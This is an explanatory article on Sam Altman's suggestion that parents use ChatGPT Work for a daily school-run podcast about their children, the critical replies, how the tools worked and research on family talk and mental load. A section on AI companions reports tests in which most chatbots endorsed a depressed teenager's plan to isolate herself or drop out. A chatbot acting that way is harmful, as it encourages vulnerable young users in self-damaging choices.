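# Sam Altman's suggestion of ChatGPT podcasts for the school run, and the criticism of it

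## Altman's post, the product it promoted and the replies

On Friday 31 July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, suggested on X (formerly Twitter) that parents use ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, to make a daily podcast about their own children to play in the car on the way to school. The animator Alex Hirsch replied, "What if you just talked to your children?" By the next morning, his reply had nearly thirteen times as many likes as Altman's post.

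The disagreement behind the joke is about whether listening to something together in a car pushes out family talk, and which household jobs people are content to hand to a machine. Researchers have studied both questions, which are easier to weigh knowing what Altman proposed and what the software could do that summer. Some of the news coverage left those two points unclear.

### The wording of the post

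Altman's post, written entirely in lower case, described a "cool use case of chatgpt work i heard last night", which was to "connect your family calendars and explain your kids' interests". ChatGPT would then make a podcast each morning for the drive to school, about "one kid's soccer game that afternoon", another child's upcoming birthday and "some news, etc." *Altman'd States*, a NextDraft newsletter item, reproduces the whole post, and the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário prints the same words.

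Altman said he had heard the idea from someone else. He did not name the person or say whether they had built a working version or only thought of one. He was not describing his own mornings, because his son was too young for school or soccer matches. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼提出用AI打造亲子晨间播客，遭网友批评* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says the son was born in 2025. Altman had, however, talked for a year about relying on ChatGPT as a new father, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he used it "constantly".

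Altman did not say how long the programme would run, whether it would address the children or the driver, or whether anyone would talk during it or afterwards. Critics and defenders have each made their own assumptions about these details, and much of the later argument is over those assumptions.

Two press reports described the post inaccurately. Shah (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman faces backlash over ChatGPT podcast idea for children*, for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, that Altman had highlighted a new feature of ChatGPT Work. OpenAI had announced no such feature; Altman was describing something a customer might do with a general tool. Another Chinese technology outlet, 量子位, wrote in *奥特曼的ChatGPT育儿大法，捅了马蜂窝* (2026) that the plan was to have AI chat with the children in the parent's place. But a podcast is a recording and can't answer a child's questions, unlike a talking toy or a chatbot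 in the back seat. Below, "family podcast" means a daily audio programme that software generates from a family's calendars and the children's interests, as Altman described.

### What ChatGPT Work was

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Work three weeks earlier, on 9 July 2026, as an "agent", meaning software that does a job in a series of steps across several programs instead of answering one question at a time. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, said the agent could gather information from a user's apps and files, break a large project into smaller steps and work on it for hours. ChatGPT Work used the same technology as Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and ran on GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model.

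OpenAI aimed the product at offices. In the announcement, it suggests that new users start with a job they already know well, and its examples are a month-end budget, a marketing brief and preparation for a sales meeting. Reuters (2026) reported the launch as a push into "workplace automation". Altman suggested using a tool that OpenAI was selling for client meetings to keep track of soccer practice. The two uses are more alike than they sound, because a tool that can prepare a morning briefing about meetings has nearly all the functions it needs to prepare one about children.

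A plugin lets ChatGPT read or act in another service, such as an email account or a calendar. The Google Calendar plugin, for instance, checks when someone is free and creates events, according to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*. A Scheduled Task is an instruction that ChatGPT carries out later without further prompting, either once, at regular times, or when some event occurs. The uses OpenAI proposed at launch included checking a set of websites every morning and sending a summary of any changes.

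OpenAI had also described something close to Altman's idea in writing. When it retired Pulse, a feature that supplied daily updates, it told users they could get much the same from a Scheduled Task, such as a morning briefing with news, sport, weather and items from their own calendar, as the business site Pulse 2.0 reported (the shared name is a coincidence). With the children's interests and a voice added, that briefing would be roughly the family podcast.

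ChatGPT Work was fairly widely available by the time Altman posted. The desktop program offered it on every plan, including the free one. On the web and on phones, it went first to the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, and Plus and Business were to follow within days. By November 2026 it ran on GPT-6 and was available on the same plans, according to OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT Work*.

### One school run, step by step

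In an invented example, Ana drives her two children to school at ten past eight. Maya is nine, plays in goal for the school team and likes octopuses. Leo is six, turns seven on Tuesday and likes trains. The family shares one Google calendar.

Ana first connects the calendar through the plugin by signing in and giving permission. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, a walkthrough from the summer of 2026, tells users to check that they have picked the right accounts. This check matters more for a family than for an office worker. If Maya's fixtures are on her father's calendar and he has not shared it with Ana, ChatGPT cannot report them.

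Ana can "explain" the children's interests, as Altman put it, by typing a few sentences into the chat about their ages, goalkeeping, octopuses and trains. OpenAI's documents describe no profile for a child, so where this information would be stored is an inference. The simplest place is the text of the instruction, which ChatGPT works from on every run. A parent could also put the programme's format in what OpenAI calls a skill, a saved description of how a user wants a job done.

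OpenAI advises doing the job once by hand before scheduling it. Ana asks for today's events and any birthday in the next week, one news story fit for a six-year-old, and a script that takes three minutes to read, which is 450 words at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute. She reads the draft, says the jokes are too babyish for Maya, and gets another. When she likes the result, she stays in the same chat and asks for a new one at 7.15 every school day. In OpenAI's own example, the user does the same with meeting notes, scheduled for nine o'clock on weekdays.

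Her subscription affects how closely the software keeps to that time. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free users can choose only a loose window such as "morning", and exact times require a paid plan. A daily podcast would use one of the three active tasks allowed on a free account, or one of the five allowed on a Plus account. These limits may have been different in July.

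The task runs at 7.15 on Thursday. If it needs only connected services, it can run on OpenAI's computers while Ana's laptop is shut. ChatGPT retrieves the day's entries, finds "Maya soccer, 4 pm" and "Leo birthday, Tuesday", searches for a news story and writes the script. The script might open with the match, add that an octopus would make a formidable goalkeeper, and count down the days to Leo's party.

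OpenAI's documents cover each of the earlier steps, or a close equivalent that differs only in subject matter, but they don't clearly cover the audio. In July OpenAI listed what ChatGPT Work could make as "sheets, slides, docs, and web apps", with no mention of audio. The help page on Scheduled Tasks lists voice chats as unsupported, so a task could not start speaking in the car at ten past eight. OpenAI's instructions for Scheduled Tasks neither offer nor exclude finished audio files, which are different from voice chats.

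Ana has a few ways round this, all inferred from what OpenAI offered at the time. She could open the morning's script on her phone and have ChatGPT read it out. OpenAI Academy's *Using voice* (2025), a guide updated in May 2026, describes conversations in which the user talks and hears the answers aloud. Setting this up at the kerb would take her a minute, and a chatbot reading out a page is not much like a podcast. Her phone's own read-aloud function would work about as well.

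Ana could instead add OpenAI's *Speech Generation Skill*, a set of instructions and a small program, written for Codex, that turns text into narration with a choice of built-in voices. A public directory had listed the skill since January 2026, six months before Altman's post. ChatGPT Work contained Codex technology, so the skill could plausibly be made to work with it. But the skill needs an API key, a credential that OpenAI issues mainly to software developers and bills separately from a ChatGPT subscription. And if the skill is only on Ana's laptop, under the rule in OpenAI's walkthrough the laptop has to be on, with the desktop program running, at a quarter past seven.

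"Have it make a podcast" is the only phrase in Altman's post that OpenAI's documents do not support. An agent that can operate a computer and write code could still produce a sound file in several ways, and the person who told Altman about it may well have had one working. But in the summer of 2026 ChatGPT Work wrote only the script on its own, which is all a parent without the patience to set up the rest would have got.

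The last step is playback over the car's speakers, which any phone can manage.

### Where a mistake gets in

Suppose the pitch is waterlogged, and at 6.40 on Thursday morning the coach cancels that day's match in the team's messaging group. Nobody thinks to update the calendar. When the task runs at 7.15, it finds "Maya soccer, 4 pm" and includes the match in the podcast. Ana may not have seen the coach's message by then, so the podcast Maya hears at 8.12 could still tell her she has a match that afternoon.

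The software worked correctly in this story, and the script accurately reported a calendar that was out of date. A better model would not help much, because the cancellation is somewhere ChatGPT cannot see, but connecting it to more sources might. If the coach cancels by email, Ana can connect Gmail and ask ChatGPT to check recent messages against the day's events, which is close to what OpenAI's meeting example does. By November she could also set up a second task that starts when an email arrives from the coach's address, if she has a Plus plan or higher. Each fix gives the software access to more of the family's correspondence.

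OpenAI's meeting example has some protections that a podcast lacks. In the sample instruction, the user asks ChatGPT to link to the original emails and calendar entries, flag missing details, and show the user the briefs before doing anything else. An office worker can click a link when something looks odd, but a driver listening to a recording has no link to click and shouldn't be looking at a screen anyway. If Ana took the obvious precaution of reading the script over breakfast, she would already know about the match and could mention it herself, which is more or less Hirsch's point.

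Other errors can occur without a cancelled match. A surprise party looks like any other entry on a shared calendar, so a programme about upcoming birthdays could give it away. Leo may lose interest in trains in September and still hear about them until Christmas, because the instruction stays as Ana wrote it until she edits it. The morning's biggest news story may be unsuitable for a six-year-old. The model can also produce false information, and Altman himself has warned people not to trust ChatGPT too far for that reason. InternetUA's *Замість розмови з дітьми — ШІ-подкаст* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the affair, recalled his warning.

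Most of these mistakes would be only slightly embarrassing, and parents working from memory make them too. But when a parent gets the match wrong, the child corrects them at once, and the parent can apologise and ring the coach. The recording can't respond to the child, so it moves on to the birthday with the mistake uncorrected.

### The replies in order

The ID number of each post on X encodes the time it was posted, so the links in InternetUA's report show fairly exactly when each post appeared. Altman posted at 16:01 Universal Time on 31 July, just after nine in the morning in California. Hirsch, who created the Disney animated series *Gravity Falls*, asked the question about talking to your children at 19:06. About twenty minutes later, the actor Mike Dargatis remarked on how far removed technology people were from normal human behaviour.

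IT之家 reported that hundreds of others joined in. One reply described "using AI in place of real human connection" as the "worst possible use case" for the technology. In *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT is a daily*, a Morning Brew report that Fortune republished, Van Leuven (2026) considered this one of the more measured criticisms. Reporters quoted it more than any other except Hirsch's. It was posted within the first day and a half, since IT之家 included it in a story published on Sunday morning in China, when it was still Saturday evening in the United States. 量子位 collected some ruder replies. One user called the idea the most anti-human use of AI they had ever seen. Another asked why Altman didn't have ChatGPT read his posts aloud to him before he published them, since that would be even cooler.

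The actor and film-maker Justine Bateman had joined the critics by 1 August. She objected to AI-generated podcasts replacing real conversation between parents and children on the school drive, according to Brett T. (2026) in *Cool Use for ChatGPT Is Not Cool at All; Justine Bateman Scolds*, an item on Twitchy, a site that gathers social media posts. Bateman had criticised the use of AI in film and television for years.

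The stand-up comedian Gianmarco Soresi posted at 00:57 Universal Time on 2 August, which was Saturday evening in America. He wrote that he could not stop thinking about the idea. He found it repulsive, and it also bothered him that the man trying to persuade America of the benefits of AI had believed people would find it attractive. Soresi was criticising Altman's judgement, whereas Hirsch had been talking about parents.

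IBTimes UK's *What If You Just Talked to Your Children?* (6 August 2026) reported that the suggestion had split opinion, with some users praising it as a practical use of AI. Supporters got far less coverage than critics, and none of their posts appeared in the coverage as regularly as Hirsch's. 量子位, in a piece that mostly mocks Altman, conceded that software that organises a family's schedule would save tired parents real work.

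### The counts, and what they are worth

Several outlets compared the response to the post with the response to Hirsch's reply. All the figures are approximate. The dates in the two middle rows are those of the reports, and the counts may be slightly older.

| Date | Altman's post | Hirsch's reply | Hirsch's likes for each of Altman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning, 1 August (Shah) | 9,600 likes, 300 reposts | 122,000 likes, 9,000 reposts | 12.7 |
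| 2 August (IT之家) | no figure | no figure | about 10 |
| 4 August (InternetUA) | no figure | no figure | nearly 20 |
| 8 August (量子位) | 11,000 likes, 3,900 reposts | 202,000 likes, 17,000 reposts | 18.4 |

By the first morning, Hirsch's reply had about 60 per cent of the likes it would have after eight days. Over the following week it gained about 80,000 more, while Altman's post gained about 1,400. People were evidently still sharing the reply after they had lost interest in the post.

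Between the first count and the last, likes on Altman's post rose by about 15 per cent, while reposts rose thirteenfold. Late enthusiasm for the family podcast would probably have brought more new likes, so people may have been sharing the post to mock it. The two outlets may also have counted different things. X distinguishes a plain repost from a "quote", in which the user adds a comment, and a count that included quotes would take in much of the mockery. The figure of 3,900 reposts is therefore too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

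The likes are good evidence of what happened on X. A very large number of accounts liked Hirsch's post, far more than liked Altman's, and the gap is too wide for the timing of the count to matter. Van Leuven wrote that Altman "didn't exactly" get "ratioed", which is slang for a post being outdone by its replies, but by likes alone this is a very clear case.

The likes are much weaker evidence of what parents think. They came from people X happened to show the reply to, not from a drawn sample, and X tends to show people more of what is already doing well, so an early lead tends to grow. X has a button for approval but no public one for disapproval, so a reader who disliked Altman's idea has to write something or like a post by someone who already has to show it publicly. A like for Hirsch's reply can mean agreement, but it can also mean that the reader found the joke funny, loves *Gravity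 Falls* or enjoys seeing Altman mocked. Many of those readers will have no children. The two totals also can't be treated as opposing votes, because one person can like both posts. For example, a parent might find the joke funny and the calendar idea handy.

None of these reports gives the number of views, which would help put the likes in context. If ten million accounts saw Hirsch's reply (an invented figure), 202,000 likes would represent about 2 per cent of them, and would not show what the other 98 per cent thought. Finding out what share of parents would want a family podcast would take a survey of a representative sample of parents, with separate questions about the calendar and the audio.

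The story had appeared in English, Chinese and Ukrainian within five days of the post, but the reports drew on one another. IT之家 relied on Business Insider and InternetUA on Futurism, while 量子位 took its background on OpenAI's hiring for family products from TechCrunch. The same few replies recur across the outlets. The coverage therefore shows how far the joke spread, but the articles are not independent evidence that the public disliked the idea.

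### No answer from Altman

Altman does not seem to have replied to Hirsch in the four months since. Shah, Van Leuven and 量子位 reported no response from him and no statement from OpenAI. The closest thing to a response was a 1 August post by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about how much people value dealing with other people. But Brockman was writing about requests between colleagues, and IT之家 made the connection to the family podcast.

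Altman has not added to the proposal, which remains a few lower-case lines about somebody else's idea, but commentators kept arguing with it. On 10 August the Singaporean broadcaster CNA republished a column by Robert Shrimsley of the Financial Times. In *Can AI improve my parenting?*, Shrimsley (2026) accepted that AI could help parents in useful ways, but did not count Altman's suggestion among them.

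## The objection that the podcast takes the parent's place

Hirsch's eight-word question leaves most of its argument unstated, but other critics stated it more fully over the following month. *AI psychosis* (2026), a 5 August column in The Spectator Australia, lists "outsourcing the car conversations with your kids" among the things people shouldn't do merely because they can. The playwright Matthew Gasda noted in UnHerd (2026) that parents and children could talk "instead of listening to a podcast about themselves".

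A fuller version came on 27 August from Plugged In, the site where the American evangelical organisation Focus on the Family reviews films, games and other media. Tsiao (2026), in *Should AI Be Making a Podcast for Your Kid’s Commute?*, asked why anyone would want to delegate time spent communicating with their own child. Talking to your children on the daily drive, Tsiao wrote, should not feel like "another menial task". (Plugged In lists Emily Tsiao as the author, although the biography beneath the text is Jonah Parker's.)

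Put together, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. The drive to school is time in which a parent and child can talk.
2. The podcast covers what they would have talked about.
3. Part of what makes that talk worth having is that the parent does it, and a machine's version lacks that part.

The critics' conclusion that a family playing the podcast gives up something good for a poor substitute follows only if the podcast replaces conversation. If it fills a silence or gets people talking, the family may have lost nothing, even if all three statements are true. Critics seldom state this assumption, and Altman's post doesn't settle it, because he never said that the parent would keep quiet.

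### The drive as time to talk

The Cap's *ChatGPT's push into parenting*, an issue of a newsletter by two mothers with seven children between them, says the car matters because the drive is one of the few parts of a family's day with no agenda, and because sitting side by side without eye contact makes some conversations easier. A nine-year-old who says school was "fine" at the kitchen table may say more in the car.

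Many families don't use the chance to talk. NextDraft's writer, whose son is about as old as the iPhone and has "never had my full attention", declined to judge other parents. Some silences also do no harm. In *AI yah! Is AI Replacing Me as a Parent?*, from the Singaporean education site Schoolbag, a parent describes feeling left out, even jealous, while watching a child laugh with an AI at the end of a good but tiring day. The parent then decided that neither of them would have been sparkling company and that "not every moment needs to mean something". Unlike a podcast, the AI could reply to the child, but the point about tired families applies to both.

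The drive is a chance to talk, but how much a family loses to a podcast depends on how often they would have talked. In the invented example, Ana's programme lasts three minutes, which leaves twelve minutes for talking on a fifteen-minute drive. On a morning when Leo is half asleep and Maya is finishing her spellings, the podcast displaces no conversation. A programme that filled the whole drive every day would be much harder to defend.

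### What a recording can cover

The claim that the podcast covers what the family would have talked about is too strong, because the match, the birthday and the news are only what the parent might bring up. ChatGPT can find "Maya soccer, 4 pm" in a calendar, but it can't find out that Maya let in five goals last week and no longer wants to play in goal, because nobody has typed that anywhere.

The critics could reply that the parent's half of the conversation matters because it prompts the child's. When Ana says, "You've got your match today," Maya groans, and Ana asks why. If the recording mentions the match and goes straight on to Leo's birthday, Maya may not get a chance to respond. Ana could pause it, but the research on shared listening, discussed later, bears on whether parents do that in practice.

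Families already play radio, music and audiobooks on the way to school, and few people think worse of them for it. *Carpool Conversations*, from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about media, is a set of podcasts meant to start discussions during commutes and other odd moments. It has playlists for each age group from the first years of school to the last. Anyone who thinks a podcast in the car must crowd out conversation would have to object to these podcasts too.

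The critics can distinguish the podcast from an audiobook by its subject. Ana could not have written *The Hobbit*, so when she plays the audiobook she isn't handing over anything that was hers to do. But a podcast about Maya's match spares Ana from having to know about the match, ask about it and listen to the answer. One of the replies that The Spectator Australia reprinted made this objection: "Nothing like AI to outsource knowing your own kids".

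That reply describes the set-up unfairly, since Ana has to know that Maya likes octopuses before she can type it in, as Tsiao also noticed. But to keep the instruction up to date, she has to find out that Leo has lost interest in trains, and he would normally tell her himself, quite possibly in the car. If the podcast displaced that talk, both the instruction and her knowledge of her son would slowly become out of date. This is the most convincing part of the critics' case, and it doesn't depend on machines being cold or creepy.

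The podcast can also help a parent start a conversation they couldn't have started without it. Suppose the children's father drives them on Thursdays and hasn't seen them since Sunday. He learns from the podcast that Maya has a match, and asks her about it.

### Bedtime stories and the parent's attention

The critics need to explain why it matters who tells a child about a match if she hears the same facts either way. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift offered an explanation in *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), while asking why children should grow up in families at all, given that families pass on unequal advantages and state-run institutions might give everyone a fairer start.

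Brighouse and Swift answer that families provide "familial relationship goods", the parts of a good life that come from being a parent or a child in a family. For example, children get loving attention from a particular adult, a sense of connection to their family's past, and the security of having someone with a special duty to care for them. Parents get an intimate relationship in which they look after the child's interests, help her to become independent, and "may, and perhaps should, know the child fully". Brighouse and Swift think nothing else can adequately substitute for these goods. They would still prefer the family even if kibbutz-style communal child-rearing produced more trustworthy citizens.

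Brighouse and Swift illustrate this with the bedtime story. Reading to a child can give her an advantage over children whose parents don't read to them, and so can an expensive private school. They think the state should protect the reading even if that somewhat reduces equality of opportunity, but they don't think the value of family life normally justifies the same protection for the school. The reading is itself part of the relationship. The parent is physically close to the child, shares a story that one of them chose and both can discuss later, helps her settle for the night, and gives her "exclusive attention" at an important time of her day.

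The parent in this example is usually reading somebody else's words aloud, so on this account a parent doesn't have to compose what the child hears. If Ana read ChatGPT's script aloud over breakfast and stopped whenever Maya interrupted, she would be doing most of what the bedtime reader does. When she plays the script in the car, she and the children are still together and may have something to discuss later, but she may not be attending to Maya while Maya hears about her own day. Brighouse and Swift therefore give the critics a good reason to care who reads the script aloud, but no reason to object to software writing it.

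It is also harder for a parent to give a child attention in the car than at bedtime. Ana is watching the road, with two children in the back, and can't give either of them her undivided attention whether or not anything is playing. So the example supports the critics less than it would if Altman had proposed a podcast for bedtime.

*What Justifies the Family*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, says the book-length version of Brighouse and Swift's argument "occasionally goes off the rails". It disputes the book's use of bedtime stories as the model of an activity that confers advantage but is justified by the closeness it creates. That dispute is about how much inequality a state should tolerate, which a podcast about football hardly affects. A more relevant doubt is whether the attention has to come from a parent. A grandmother who drives on Wednesdays can give Maya loving attention,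 and so can a neighbour who shares the school run. Brighouse and Swift's claim that nothing can replace the family is about a whole childhood, and it sounds exaggerated when applied to one drive. But this doesn't help the podcast's defenders, because a recording can't listen to Maya as her grandmother does.

Brighouse and Swift's account also offers less guidance on individual choices than critics of Altman might like. They were writing about what states must leave parents free to do, and they warned that a parent who wanted to learn what she may legitimately do for her children would be disappointed. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), a reply to critics, they described parents' rights as the minimum that allows this kind of relationship to exist. A family needs substantial opportunity for closeness, and one that talks over supper and reads at bedtime has it, whatever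 plays in the car. They also think intimate relationships depend on discretion, which is a reason for strangers on X to leave Ana's mornings alone, and on spontaneity, which is a reason for Ana to hesitate before scheduling the same programme for every school day.

### Less talk, worse talk and not caring

People who say that the podcast "replaces" the parent may mean that the family will talk less, that its conversations will get worse, or that a parent who plays it doesn't care. Any of these complaints could be true without the others.

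Researchers can find out whether families talk less by recording them and counting the exchanges. Their measurements come later in this reference. Taken literally, Hirsch's question is about whether the family talks less, since he asked about talking and didn't mention its quality or the parent's motives.

Talk can get worse even if the amount stays the same. Suppose Ana and Maya used to spend five minutes on why Maya dreads being in goal and now spend five minutes laughing about an octopus goalkeeper. They would be talking for just as long, but Ana would know less about her daughter. (On other mornings, the joke might be just what Maya needs.) In *AI Social Companions and Youth*, an advice page for parents from Children and Screens, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark offers a rough test of quality: if the child is talking more than the adult, things are going well. Neither of them talks much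 while a recording plays, so the result of Clark's test depends on how they talk after it ends. The Cap similarly distinguishes technology that fills "the cracks" in family life from technology that replaces the conversation itself.

The charge of not caring concerns the parent's attitude, so it could hold even if the family talked as much as before. Before Altman's post, Le Conte (2026) had already made the charge about toys containing chatbots, in *If you have kids but can't be arsed to speak to them*. The reply that Van Leuven singled out, about AI "in place of real human connection", combines the charge with a prediction that there will be less connection.

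Tsiao's line about a menial task is also a criticism of parents who regard conversation as a chore and are glad to be rid of it. Such a parent would deserve the criticism, but Altman didn't describe one. He called the podcast "cool" and didn't mention saving effort. Tsiao inferred the attitude from the way technology companies sell AI to households as a convenience, which is a reasonable inference about the marketing but a much weaker one about any particular parent. Someone who spends an evening connecting calendars and rewriting jokes for a nine-year-old is plainly making an effort for her, even if the result is odd.

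Maya's view would matter most. She might see the programme as a treat her mother made for her or as a way of keeping her quiet, probably depending on what Ana does the rest of the time. This report also later covers experiments in which psychologists tested how adults judge people who hand personal tasks to AI.

### The evidence from AI companions

Tsiao supports the argument by saying that, according to research, children who become too used to interacting with an AI chatbot may find it harder to develop social skills and communicate with people. The claim links to the same Children and Screens page that contains Clark's test. The page is a tip sheet, based on a December 2025 webinar, about AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

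Much of the page is cautious expert opinion. The psychologist Anne Maheux says "it's possible" that attached children will have deficits in social skills, either because they miss chances to learn them or because skills they already have weaken. She also says there is very little research so far on parenting around AI. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* concludes that "we are still learning" how chatbots affect teenagers. Tsiao kept the "may", but "research shows" implies firmer findings than the page contains.

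According to the page, Clark posed as a troubled teenager on ten leading chatbot products and proposed a series of bad ideas. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, and four supported dropping out of school. This is a good reason to keep vulnerable teenagers away from such products. But the harm came from the chatbots' replies to what the user told them, and a podcast about a football match doesn't reply to its listeners.

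Most of the other dangers also depend on a conversation. Maheux worries that chatbots agree with everything, so that children come to expect the same of friends and parents. Clark worries that a companion with no needs of its own gives a child no practice in caring for others. AACAP's *AI Chatbots*, a guide for parents from the American child psychiatrists' association, warns that some teenagers may come to prefer a companion to their friends or family. In Axios' *AI companions* (2025), the researcher Pilyoung Kim describes chatbots giving children the impression that relationships with them are better than human ones, by saying things like "I understand better than your brother". According to Axios, researchers consider the interactions that feel most human the most dangerous. By that standard, a three-minute bulletin is among the safer uses of AI.

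Evidence about younger children has the same limit. Le Conte recounts a Cambridge University study of Gabbo, a talking toy for three- to five-year-olds. The problem was again the reply: when a five-year-old told the toy "I love you", it responded with a reminder to follow the guidelines. On a UChicago News podcast, Dana Suskind, who wrote a book on raising children in the age of AI, warns against handing parenting over to AI. But that argument is about how human interaction builds a baby's brain in the first years of life, and Maya is nine and Leo is six.

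Some of the worries about companions also apply to a recording. Any medium can take up time that a child would have spent with people, although a companion that a teenager talks to all evening takes up far more than Ana's programme. Maheux and Clark both say that children learn from how their parents use technology, and a parent who starts the podcast every morning before anyone has spoken is setting an example too. Their advice is sensible, though neither cites a measurement of the effect. Maheux also thinks children would become less attached to companions if the companions were less personalised, and a podcast built around one child's hobbies is about as personalised as audio can be. Children grow fond of television presenters who don't know them. We can't tell from the research on companions whether they would grow fond of a synthetic voice that knew their hobbies, or whether it would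 matter if they did.

All of this assumes that the podcast is a recording. If Ana had ChatGPT read the script aloud in a voice conversation instead, Leo could interrupt to ask whether octopuses have knees, get an answer and ask something else. He would then be talking to a chatbot, and much more of the research Tsiao cited would apply to him.

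## The case for giving family organisation to AI

Hally Peck and her husband have two children and demanding jobs. IT之家 included her in its report on the mockery of Altman, drawing on her interview with the news site Business Insider. Peck uses AI agents to manage her work calendar, the children's school schedules and activities, birthday reminders and childcare, because she considers time the most precious thing her family has.

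Peck was defending the use of AI to organise family life. IT之家 quotes nothing from her about a podcast, and she may have given the interview before Altman posted. Byoviral's *How AI is becoming part of the American family* (2026), a news aggregator's page from 25 July, lists a Business Insider piece by a working mother who manages "childcare, our family calendar, and my mental load" with AI agents. The listing doesn't name the mother, but she sounds like Peck. privacyux, a Chinese-language newsletter on design and privacy, presents Peck as someone who saw Altman's suggestion as a lifeline, which is more than her quoted words support. A reader could agree with Peck about calendars and with Hirsch about the drive to school.

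Allison Stern made a commercial version of Peck's argument two months before Altman's post, in *The most contrarian and durable bet in AI is 85 million moms* (Stern, 2026). She wrote that mothers have always wanted "outcomes, not interfaces". She argued that when the furnace breaks or the childcare falls through, a mother already has more information than she can use and wants someone to solve the problem. Stern took the idea from Julien Bek of the investment firm Sequoia, who had argued that the next great companies would sell a business its finished accounts instead of a tool for doing them.

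Stern has a financial interest in persuading people of this. She founded Mother Ventures, a fund that has put $4 million into fourteen companies, including two she praises in the article. By her figures, 85 million American mothers control about $2.4 trillion of spending a year. That explains why companies want them as customers, but it isn't evidence that AI helps them.

The podcast does badly by Stern's own standard. In most of her examples, a person comes to help: Coral Care sends a therapist to the family's home, and Rosie supplies childcare and housekeeping. The AI does the scheduling and paperwork out of the mother's sight. Ana's podcast gives her more information, but she still has to find Maya's goalkeeping gloves.

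### The work of keeping track

Sociologists call the work that Peck hands over "cognitive labour". In a 2019 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Allison Daminger divided it into four stages: anticipating a household's needs, identifying ways to meet them, deciding between the options, and monitoring the result. In privacyux's example, someone foresees that the nappies will run out, finds out where to buy more, chooses a brand and checks that the parcel has come. For Leo's birthday, Ana realises early that he will want a party, looks up halls and swimming pools, settles on one with the children's father, and chases the parents who haven't replied.

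Daminger interviewed both partners in 35 couples. The women did more of this work overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while men and women took part in the decisions about equally. A father could therefore say truthfully that he and his wife decide everything together, while she feels that she runs the house alone. They both see the decisions, but he may not see her notice that one is due or check afterwards that it worked, because she can do both in her head while doing something else.

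Thirty-five couples are too few to give a national figure, but surveys also find that mothers do more of this work. In one American study, mothers did an average of 71 per cent of the cognitive labour at home and fathers 29 per cent, counting childcare, cleaning, scheduling, finances and relationships. In a Pew Research Center poll published in 2023, the vast majority of parents in opposite-sex households said the mother spent more time managing schedules. These are people's own estimates, and most people notice their own planning more than their partner's, so the exact split is uncertain.

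Cooper (2026), in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, adds that couples divide this work even more unequally than housework or childcare, and that mothers with a disproportionate share have higher rates of depression, stress and burnout. These health findings are correlations, and a mother who is already depressed may find the same jobs heavier.

Family organisation involves noticing and remembering small things. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a five-year-old in Kansas City, Kansas, who came home unhappy because he couldn't borrow a library book until he returned the last one. His family hadn't realised that books were due on a different day each week, as set out in a printed timetable he had brought home from kindergarten. They only had to notice the timetable and remember it each week, with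 no decisions to make. Computers are good at remembering, but someone would have had to notice the paper timetable first.

### What family apps already do

Several companies sell software for this work, and Van Leuven summarised a New Yorker feature about them. Ollie, Cozi and Ava can use a family's emails and calendars to text them about the day's main events. They also keep track of birthdays, store shared lists and warn of deadlines for bills and registrations. Skylight and Cozyla make smart calendars that show everyone's plans on a shared display and can also track children's rewards and show family photographs. The Persistent's *Alexa, How Do I Stop This Meltdown?* describes Milo, which sends parents a daily rundown of what needs doing and works by text message so that they don't have to open an app.

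Some users report benefits other than saving time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed Courtney Johnson, a San Antonio researcher and mother of two who can't eat gluten and works a different schedule from her husband. The couple's daily texts about dinner used to set off arguments. Now Ollie suggests the meals, they review the suggestions once a week before shopping, and Johnson says that "little tension point" has gone.

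Jesse Genet, a former start-up chief executive with seven children in a blended family, is an extreme example. Her AI agents buy groceries, help run the children's home schooling and handle legal and financial paperwork, according to Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026). Moneywise's *‘Mommy is talking to her robot’* puts the cost at up to $3,000 a month.

Families with money also pay people to do this work. Abrahams (2026), in *One mom tallied 23 hours a week of household work*, reported that Kelly Hubbell founded Sage Haus after counting 23 hours of household work in her week. The company places "house managers" with families in the United States and Canada. Few people would accuse Hubbell's clients of replacing themselves as parents because someone else books the dentist. Peck can fairly ask why it would be worse for a program to do it.

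OpenAI has used a similar number. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, wrote in 2025 that the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on "domestic work, logistics, and errands", according to Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025). Simo was introducing Pulse, a daily-update feature that OpenAI later retired. But domestic work includes cooking and laundry, which software that reads a calendar can't do, so it could save an unknown fraction of those 20 hours.

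### How many parents use AI, and for what

The best recent figures come from *AI and Parenting*, Lurie Children's Hospital's survey of 1,004 American parents in April 2026. Eighty-one per cent had used AI to help with parenting. Of those, 43 per cent used it weekly and 15 per cent every day, so about one in eight of all the parents used it daily. Two in three said AI had reduced their mental load, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 58 minutes a week.

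The five most common purposes were health information (53 per cent), meal planning and grocery lists (49 per cent), advice on behaviour (43 per cent), homework (42 per cent) and planning activities or crafts (37 per cent). Keeping the family's schedule isn't among them, and most of this use differs from Peck's. The survey shows that it is normal for American parents to ask AI a question about their children, but not that many have an agent running the calendar. A podcast every morning would also mean using AI more often than most of them do.

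Individual enthusiasts report saving far more than 58 minutes. In *I use AI to run my household* (2026), Cara Katz says she has saved at least ten hours a week. Scheduling saves her the most time, because she used to spend most Sundays planning the week for her family of three. Both numbers could be right. Katz works from home and has no organised childcare, so she had a lot of planning to cut, and TechNews' *職業婦女靠 AI 工具打理零碎家務，「把時間買回來」陪孩子* (2026) reports that she has about six years' experience with AI at work. But people who write articles about how much time AI saves them are unlikely to be typical, so the survey average is a better guide for an ordinary family, though it also relies on guesses.

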